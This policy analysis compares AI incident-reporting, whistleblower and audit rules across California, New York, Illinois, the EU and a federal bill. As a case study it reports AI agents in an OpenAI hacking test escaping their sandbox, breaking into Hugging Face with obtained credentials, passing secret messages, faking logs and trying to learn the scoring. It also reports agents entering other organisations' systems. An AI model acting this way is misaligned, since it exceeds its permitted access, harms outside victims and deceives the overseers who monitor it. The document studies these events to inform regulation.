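SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
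4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the fourth can happen before anyone has suffered harm.

The developer has 15 days from "discovering" the incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law does not define discovery or require a developer to look for incidents. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief, plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

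If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, which limits its usefulness. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and threaten to use them to attack a hospital. Until somebody is hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident under the first trigger, so the 24 hours do not start.

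Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. Cal OES or the attorney general can pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. The law does not require Cal OES to investigate, warn other developers or tell the victim. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request and will see only the anonymized annual summary that starts in 2027.

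The first summary may contain little. At a legislative hearing on August 10, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents, but he did not mention any report filed through the portal.

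### Other triggers and deadlines

SB 1047 would have covered more events and given developers less time. Under the bill, as summarized in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, developers had to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting a covered model or a version of it that they controlled. The bill defined this as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not the harm occurred, through one of four routes: a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorized use to cause critical harm. Developers had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of the incident or having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had happened, so they could not have delayed the deadline by putting off a final conclusion.

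New York's legislature first passed a similar definition in the RAISE Act, but the law as signed follows California's. It kept the 72-hour deadline, which is also in the pending FRONTIER Act. Illinois's SB 315 allows 15 days, as California does. The shorter deadline doesn't matter for an event that falls outside the definition, so New York could miss the same incidents as California.

The EU Code of Practice sets its deadlines by the kind of harm:

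| Kind of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code also requires updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. A developer has longer to report a death than a break-in. This makes sense because it can take a while to establish that a model contributed to someone's death, and a stolen model or a compromised network can do more damage every day.

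### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide their skill. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the August hearing, describes how two models found a previously unknown flaw in the software connecting their test environment to the internet. They got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, obtained credentials and entered part of the company's live systems. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

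Many copies of the models ran as separate agents and cooperated. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the hearing that the agents had improvised a way to pass information between test runs through shared software. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the resulting message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. The evaluation group METR (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

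OpenAI published its first account on July 21. Mission Local reported that the company had noticed irregular activity as early as May. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar behavior in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time.

The incident compares with SB 53's four triggers as follows:

| Trigger | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | The agents entered another company's systems and injured nobody | No |
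| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An autonomous cyberattack, but with no known harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | The agents escaped their test environment but injured nobody | No |
| Deception showing materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents left secret messages and faked parts of their logs | Arguably |

Snow told the hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, and that the state knew about it only because OpenAI had chosen to disclose it. He did not go through the triggers one by one, but he was clearly right about the first three.

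The fourth is closer. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which would rule this incident out, but the statute exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not whether its agents would falsify their logs, so the exemption probably does not apply. It is harder to say whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents had broken into a company without human direction while hiding some of what they did, and a similar attack on a power grid or a bank could be far more destructive. OpenAI could reply that it lowered safeguards for the test and that released models have several more layers of protection.

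A cautious developer would have reported the incident. Cal OES could also have asked for a report on this ground, but Snow may not have known about the faked logs. He gave his view before METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their findings in late August. The office did not change its position afterward. In September, a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Any duty to report also depended on whether the models were large enough to count as frontier models.

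Officials have made the law sound narrower than it is. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that a loss of control counted only if it could foreseeably lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but an injury to one person is enough under the third trigger. The committee's background paper says developers must report incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits the deception trigger, the only one that might have applied.

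### The amendment that required harm

The third trigger would probably have covered the break-in if legislators had not changed it in the bill's final weeks. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one amendment made "to address opposition concerns" limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an explainer written when the bill passed, identifies these kinds as the theft of weights and the loss of control. Before the amendment, both counted even if no one was hurt.

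Under the earlier wording, OpenAI would have had to argue that agents which escaped their test environment and attacked a stranger were still under its control, and it might have done so. When asked about the law at the hearing, Lindsay said that loss of control has technical and legal meanings that depend on several factors, including whether humans could contain the model's actions. Lindsay also said that OpenAI could not yet classify the incident.

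The amendment did prevent some unnecessary reports. SB 53 does not define loss of control, and a broad reading could include an agent that deletes the wrong file. But physical injury is a poor test of whether an incident is serious, because most damage from hacking is not physical. The government also needs to know about stolen model weights before the thief uses them.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right, because the agents acted in ways no user had requested and the bill did not require actual injury. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

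A report on the irregular activity in May might have done more good than a faster report on the break-in. Suppose OpenAI discovered the break-in on July 13, the last day of the hacking that Hugging Face counted. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by July 16, the EU's five-day limit by July 18 and California's 15-day limit by July 28, all after the attack. A report on the May activity would have given the state more than a month to ask what OpenAI was doing about it.

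### The Medicare breach and other victims

Outside organizations other than Hugging Face were also affected. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Australia's public health insurance system in June, but that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Mission Local also cites a Reuters report tying OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

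SB 53 would not have helped Australia much. Without an injury, only the deception trigger could have required a report, and OpenAI would have sent it to California. The law does not list foreign governments among the bodies to which Cal OES and the attorney general may forward reports.

The Australian case shows why notifying the state is not enough. The organization that an AI agent has broken into is best placed to change its passwords and check what the agent took. California's data-breach law has required companies to tell residents about stolen personal data since 2003, but the state's frontier AI law has no equivalent duty to victims. Anthropic told the hearing that it notified the organizations its models had entered, although no frontier AI law required it to.

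### Deadlines that arrive before the facts

A developer in the middle of an incident may not know what its model did, let alone why. Lindsay said that outside specialists were helping OpenAI go through billions of agent actions. Three weeks after its first public statement, OpenAI had not finished its full report. With a 72-hour deadline, a company might send the government guesses or assign engineers to paperwork when they are still trying to contain the model.

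None of these laws requires a full explanation within three days, though this would be a good objection if they did. OpenAI did not have to analyze billions of actions to write that its agents had entered another company's systems. Lawmakers have reached the same compromise in other fields. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives companies 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal-data breach to report it, lets them supply the details in stages, and allows a late report if they explain the delay. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting major cyberattacks, with later updates, and a 24-hour deadline for reporting ransom payments.

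California's SB 53 gives a company more time to file its first report, 15 days, but makes later corrections optional. The state would be better served by requiring a brief notice within 72 hours and a fuller report a month or two later. The EU Code comes closest to this, though it also allows 15 days for the first report on some harms.

### Too many reports or too few

A company that fears a penalty for staying silent may report everything. That happened when the GDPR took effect in 2018. In September of that year, James Dipple-Johnstone, then a deputy commissioner at Britain's data-protection regulator, said its breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week. He said about a third of the callers decided after talking to staff that their breach did not need reporting. He added that some companies were reporting too much to appear transparent or because they thought they had to report every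 breach.

The danger of too many reports is much smaller for frontier AI. Britain's regulator received reports from the whole economy, whereas SB 53 covers a handful of developers. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into real organizations' systems. A rule requiring reports of unauthorized access to outside systems would have added three reports from that search, a manageable number. Cal OES would still need a way to decide which reports to pursue first, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) lists as one of the main choices facing California.

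Under-reporting is the more serious problem in cybersecurity. When the FBI shut down the Hive ransomware group in January 2023, it had been inside the group's network for months and knew who the victims were. FBI Director Christopher Wray said only about 20% of them had reported the attacks to law enforcement. Most of the others were not breaking a reporting law, so a compulsory rule should produce more reports, but the figure shows how reluctant organizations are to volunteer bad news.

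Fear of lawsuits makes developers more reluctant to report incidents. A written account of what went wrong can help a plaintiff or a prosecutor, and California's attorney general, who may receive the incident reports, also sues developers. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests but does not bar their use in court. The penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million, and an honest report could cost a large developer far more. The reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company can also protect itself by not investigating closely.

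Outside investigations may also be incomplete. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their inquiry covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the irregular activity in May.

Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate aviation. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. It has received more than two million reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not if it involves a crime or an accident. The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks offers companies similar protection by keeping their reports out of evidence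 in lawsuits and limiting how regulators can use them for enforcement.

California could protect incident reports as aviation does and still let the attorney general prove a violation from logs and testimony. It could also take reports of near misses, such as an agent that finds a way out of its test environment but attacks nobody. The comparison with aviation has limits, because airlines produce thousands of similar events, while a few AI companies might produce a few dozen unusual ones. NASA can also hide a pilot's identity more easily than Cal OES can hide which company built a model.

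### Reports that help attackers

Releasing an incident report could be risky because it might describe an unfixed flaw or show how an agent got past a company's monitoring. The Legislature accepted this concern when it exempted reports from the public-records law, writing that their release could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A developer can also keep a report safe by leaving out technical details, since the law requires only a short statement.

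Complete secrecy can also delay the discovery of similar incidents at other developers. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had published what happened at Hugging Face. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that an outside evaluator had left an internet connection open during tests in which Claude had been told it had no internet access. Some of the organizations whose systems Claude entered had names similar to the fictional targets in the test. Anthropic might not have discovered this for months if OpenAI had sent only a confidential report to Cal OES, whose first annual summary was not due until 2027.

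OpenAI said it had also begun sharing lessons about safe testing with American and British government testers. A reporting agency could share lessons routinely by sending other developers a short warning, without naming the company involved, as soon as it learned of a new kind of failure. SB 53 neither forbids nor provides for such warnings.

### Reports from employees

If a company decides that an incident does not qualify for reporting, or never looks into it, the state may have to rely on someone inside the company to disclose it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against some employees, called "covered employees," for disclosing certain information. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company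 has broken SB 53.

Under California's new AI law, an employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. *California’s new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with providing a secure channel and making companies post notices of employees' rights.

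The main criticism is that few people qualify for protection. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An investigation by the San Francisco Public Press found that earlier versions of the bill covered any employee, contractor, officer or board member, until amendments made between September 2 and September 5, 2025 narrowed the definition. Newsom's expert group had recommended covering contractors and third parties. The investigation also found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

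At OpenAI, for example, a safety researcher who noticed agents exchanging secret messages in May would probably have counted as a covered employee. An engineer who maintained the software the agents used might not have, and a contractor running the tests would not have.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said companies feared that people would misuse the protections and expose trade secrets, and that this risk grew with the number of people covered. But SB 53 protects only disclosures to officials and certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect an employee who gives a secret to a rival or a newspaper, so Gandhi's argument is a weak reason to exclude contractors who report to the attorney general.

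SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic danger exists, and the employee does not have to wait for an injury or be proved right. The San Francisco Public Press therefore goes too far in another criticism, that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred or if they accurately predict a catastrophe. Its comparison table also marks SB 53 as offering no protection before harm. The newspaper seems to have applied the definition of a critical safety incident to the employee's disclosure, but the statute uses that definition only to decide who is covered. When the newspaper asked Wiener whether the protection applied before harm, he correctly answered, "I think it would be before or after". Because the danger must be catastrophic, a warning about a hacking incident on the scale of the Hugging Face one might not qualify unless it revealed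 a larger risk.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job, but only when they report a suspected violation of the law, and it does not cover contractors. An engineer outside the safety team would therefore be protected for reporting that the company had missed an SB 53 deadline, but not for reporting that a lawful test was dangerous. New York's general law protects contractors too, and it covers reports of serious dangers to public health and safety, so the RAISE Act's lack of a whistleblower section is less of a problem than it looks.

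SB 53's employee protections cover more models than its other rules do. Wiener told legislators in a September 2025 hearing, transcribed by CalMatters, that the protections also apply to smaller models. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic danger from a model too small for the incident rule.

### Proposals to change the incident rules

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, and also proposed a narrow definition of the incidents developers would have to watch for. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the definition covers conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

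The new definition would do more than the extension. SB 53's incident rule already covers models that a company has not released, and its report form includes a question about internal use. OpenAI escaped the rule because nobody was injured and the state did not apply the deception trigger, not because the models were under evaluation. OpenAI's definition would make break-ins like the one at Hugging Face reportable. It would also remove much of the vagueness about loss of control, since a company usually knows whether its agent has entered someone else's network without permission.

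The definition would still exclude some serious events, such as an agent escaping its test environment without attacking an outsider, or disabling a website without accessing confidential information. It also does not cover the theft of a developer's own model weights, so California would have to separately remove the injury requirement from its reporting trigger for weight theft.

Others suggested different changes. Guru told the hearing that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and asked whether SB 53's size threshold should be lower. Bauer-Kahan said the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about cyberattacks, and Snow offered to work with the Legislature if the thresholds needed to change. Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local he would rather have a federal AI Safety Institute regulate reinforcement learning,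 which he blamed for the OpenAI incident.

California could combine the best of these ideas by requiring developers to send a short notice within 72 hours whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, escapes containment or has its weights stolen, and to tell the victim as well as the state. Cal OES cannot make these changes by regulation. SB 53 lets it accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of the state's, but only the Legislature can change what counts as an incident.

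## Third-party audits

Incident reporting relies mainly on developers to notice and disclose incidents. Audits require developers to open their records to an outsider even when nothing seems to have gone wrong. Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and Congress is considering a stricter requirement.

### What an audit examines

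The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Suppose a framework promises that a safety committee will review the results of biological-weapons tests before each release. The auditor would compare the dates of the tests, the committee's decision and the release, but would not have to judge whether the tests were any good. Incident reports fall under a separate section of the law, which the audit does not cover. (That section gives developers 72 hours to report, not the 15 days that CSIS lists.)

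The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier safety and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the law gives no agency the power to define them.

Auditors can see all materials they reasonably need, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The auditors must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions and send the same version to the state. Even if the attorney general asks for the report, the developer can keep the redactions,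 so the state would probably need a subpoena to see the rest.

The Great American AI Act draft would have gone further by requiring large developers to hire "independent verification organizations" to check both their compliance and the adequacy of their safeguards twice a year, according to DLA Piper. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have licensed these verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would require licenses only for verifiers who judge the adequacy of safeguards, and its rules for compliance auditors closely follow Illinois's. It would also give the licensing power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of CAISI.

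| | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who undergoes it | Large developers | Large developers | Very large developers |
| Main question | Did the developer follow the law's publication rules and its own framework? | Did it follow its own framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Who may do it | Any competent party with no financial interest | Same | Only licensed organizations |
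| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What the government receives | Redacted report | Redacted report and an unredacted copy | Full report, at the same time as the developer |

The U.S. House bill also gives auditors and verifiers access to a developer's staff and systems, whereas Illinois mentions only "materials", so an Illinois auditor might have no right to interview an engineer or test a safeguard.

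### The legislative history

Audit requirements for frontier AI developers have often failed to become law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits. According to CSIS, California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. New York's RAISE Act also began with an audit requirement, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the text that Hochul signed. Both laws now require developers only to disclose how much they used outside evaluators.

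NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed the audit clause in Illinois's bill, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The two companies' support made it harder to argue that developers could not accept an audit. Michigan's pending bill also requires audits.

The EU had a similar dispute over outside evaluation, in which experts test a model rather than check a company's conduct. The AI Act lets developers evaluate their own models, but the Code of Practice requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find suitable experts. According to CSIS, industry objected that this went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade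 their own homework". Industry was right about the text of the Act, but a developer that dislikes the requirement can decline to sign the Code.

### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

In her testimony for NetChoice, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) warned that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". She argued that nobody certifies auditors of frontier safety and no professional body has written standards for them. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) raised the same objection and asked Illinois to study the problem first. It cited Virginia, which has told a state agency to find out whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license verifiers.

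This is a strong objection to requiring an auditor to certify that a model is safe, because experts disagree about how to measure safety. It is much weaker against SB 315, under which auditors check whether a company did what it promised. Assurance firms routinely do this kind of work, and they already apply general standards to subjects other than accounts, such as companies' climate reports. The law allows a firm without AI specialists to hire some.

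The NYU Stern Center also replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to develop the missing methods. A study alone would give auditing firms little reason to train anyone. The center suggests that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency publish nonbinding guidance on adequate audits, which would partly make up for the lack of rulemaking power.

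Illinois makes no exception if every qualified auditor is busy. A developer that cannot find one faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. Copying the EU's exception would solve this, although a company might then make little effort to find an auditor. The FRONTIER Act has a better solution for its more demanding assessments. It would give existing very large developers a year to hire a verifier, starting when the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take a client. That first verifier might be too small to serve them all, so the bill should tie the deadline to the number of available places. It does require a yearly report to Congress on how many verifiers exist and whether they can meet demand.

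### False assurance

Bos also called the audit requirement "theater", arguing that auditors cannot check compliance with undefined terms. Two of her main examples, a ban on "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and a rule about children's emotional distress, do not appear in the law as enrolled. Her broader worry is reasonable, since the public could easily mistake a clean audit for proof that a model is safe.

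A company can pass an audit by promising very little. The NYU Stern Center quotes one framework's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input", which the developer cannot violate. Under SB 315, a company with a short, general framework could pass more easily than a rival with detailed commitments. SB 53 already gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, and audits would therefore strengthen it.

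Third-party audits would help when a framework is specific. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project could not see OpenAI's internal evidence about the model's autonomy. An auditor could have examined that evidence and established which safeguards were in place. But the auditor would still have had to decide what OpenAI's "ambiguous" wording meant, and a generous reading would have cleared the company.

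The FRONTIER Act reduces both problems by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks. Its verifiers would also judge whether the safeguards were adequate, which is the more useful question for the public but has the least settled answer. Judging adequacy means weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could disagree widely about both.

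### Auditors who depend on their clients

For Bullock, the trouble with Illinois's system is that auditors will compete to be undemanding. His argument runs as follows:

1. A developer chooses and pays its own auditor.
2. It will tend to prefer the auditor that causes it the least difficulty.
3. Auditors who want business will therefore compete to cause little difficulty.
4. Without rules to prevent this, only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after an accident discourages a developer from hiring a rubber stamp.

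Illinois bans paying auditors for a particular result, but an auditor still has a reason to please a developer that might hire it again next year. Bullock thinks the Illinois clause is well designed, but he doubts that the state can run a complex auditing program for companies based elsewhere. He favors federal rules on licensing, conflicts of interest and minimum standards. The June draft would have let CAISI write those rules.

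Financial auditing offers some evidence for both the problem and the remedy. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors of public companies from selling those clients many other services, requiring a committee of each company's board to choose the auditor, and creating a regulator to inspect audit firms.

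Those inspections seem to help. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies. Auditors in countries that admitted the American inspectors were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls. But inspection has not made auditing reliable. In 2023, the regulator found that 46% of the audits it reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. That figure is high for a mature profession with detailed standards, even though the regulator chooses many of these audits because they look risky, and weak evidence does not mean the accounts were wrong.

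A more direct test comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their auditors. In a 2013 study, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. Auditors chosen and paid by AI developers would have much the same incentives, but rechecking their work would be less conclusive because a developer's safeguards are harder to measure than emissions.

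The FRONTIER Act adopts some of these remedies. A verifier would have to disclose its funding, show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, much as Gujarat rechecked readings. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, likes that the bill would license competing organizations and let the government revoke a license when a verifier's work fails in practice.

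Competition among verifiers is useful only if they compete to be accurate, but under the bill the developer would still choose and pay its verifier. Because catastrophes are rare, a lax verifier could keep its license for years before an accident exposed it. The bill also makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. That immunity might persuade cautious firms to enter a new market, but it removes another reason for verifiers to be careful. Assigning verifiers from a licensed pool, and paying them out of fees on developers, would reduce the incentive to please developers more directly. None of these measures would improve audits that check only compliance, because those auditors would need no license.

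### What follows a bad finding

Under SB 315, the attorney general has grounds to seek a fine if an auditor finds that a developer broke its own framework. The law does not require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations, so the state has nothing to enforce if the auditor finds that a promise in the framework was too weak.

Bullock thought the June draft had a similar gap. CAISI could have penalized a developer for failing to hire a verifier or withholding records, but the draft didn't make clear what would happen if the verifier found the safeguards inadequate. The FRONTIER Act is clearer about what follows a verifier's report. A very large developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The verifier would have another seven days to say whether that was enough, and the government would receive the verifier's opinion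 within 30 days of the original report. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The gap remains when safeguards are inadequate but a catastrophe is not imminent. The Under Secretary must set rules for when corrective action is mandatory, but the penalties for violating the verification section do not expressly cover breaking those rules. Congress could close the gap by making it a violation to ignore a mandatory correction.

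Even clear penalties need officials to enforce them. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said of the June draft that without federal workers to enforce it, "it's just words on paper". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, who thought it was riskier to go without independent verifiers than to rely on them. They can both be right, because verifiers can do the technical work but cannot impose fines.

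### Trade secrets and the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

NetChoice praised the June draft overall but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", which it said could put "entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records" at risk. Auditors would have access to much more than readers of a published framework, and an auditor who works for two rivals could carry ideas between them. Confidentiality rules reduce this risk but don't remove it. Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted this risk voluntarily in the autumn of 2026.

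In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and said it expected Anthropic to revise the report. This suggests that outside criticism can have some effect without a legal penalty. But evaluators had limited freedom to publish. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it wrote.

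Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

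METR's first major report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely give its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgment on the points where another expert might have disagreed.

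OpenAI's program is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo Research have four months to look for models that try to subvert their own alignment or control, and the group may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

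Sam Altman promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the program fell short of Altman's pledge.

These arrangements are strong evidence against the claim that nobody can examine a frontier developer without ruining its business. They also show that it is useful to examine more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An SB 315 auditor could check whether a company followed its procedures during that period, if the company's framework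 covered them.

The arrangements are less reassuring about whether there are enough qualified auditors. METR is working at both companies, and each team is answering only a few questions. The White House accord will increase demand for qualified people, since all six signatories have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December. More people are qualified to audit compliance than to judge whether safeguards are adequate, which is a good reason to begin with compliance audits.

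Independence is also hard to achieve in such a small field. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. SB 315 prohibits only financial interests, but it requires the auditor's report to disclose any other conflicts. A ban on close personal ties would be sensible for the people leading an audit, but extending it to everyone with friends at a developer would exclude many of the few qualified people.

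Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but those supervisors work for a government that can punish the bank. SB 315, the Illinois law, at least gives auditors a legal right to the materials they need. It should also give the state a right to the auditors' full reports, as the FRONTIER Act would. The law already exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, but it doesn't require developers to send them to the state.

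## Liability, penalties and powers to stop a model

An auditor can report that a developer's safeguards are too weak, but under the three state laws the developer may release the model anyway. SB 1047 would have allowed the developer to be sued for that choice, and several 2026 federal proposals would let the government stop a model. Developers have more to lose from these provisions than from any others, and the debate about them has been the least accurate.

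### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill that the California Legislature passed in August 2024 would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and build the capability for a "full shutdown". Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

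Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not count.

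**Reasonable care** is the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which a court asks what a sensible person in the defendant's position would have done. The bill required courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how well the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. A developer that did well on all four would have had a good defense even if a catastrophe followed.

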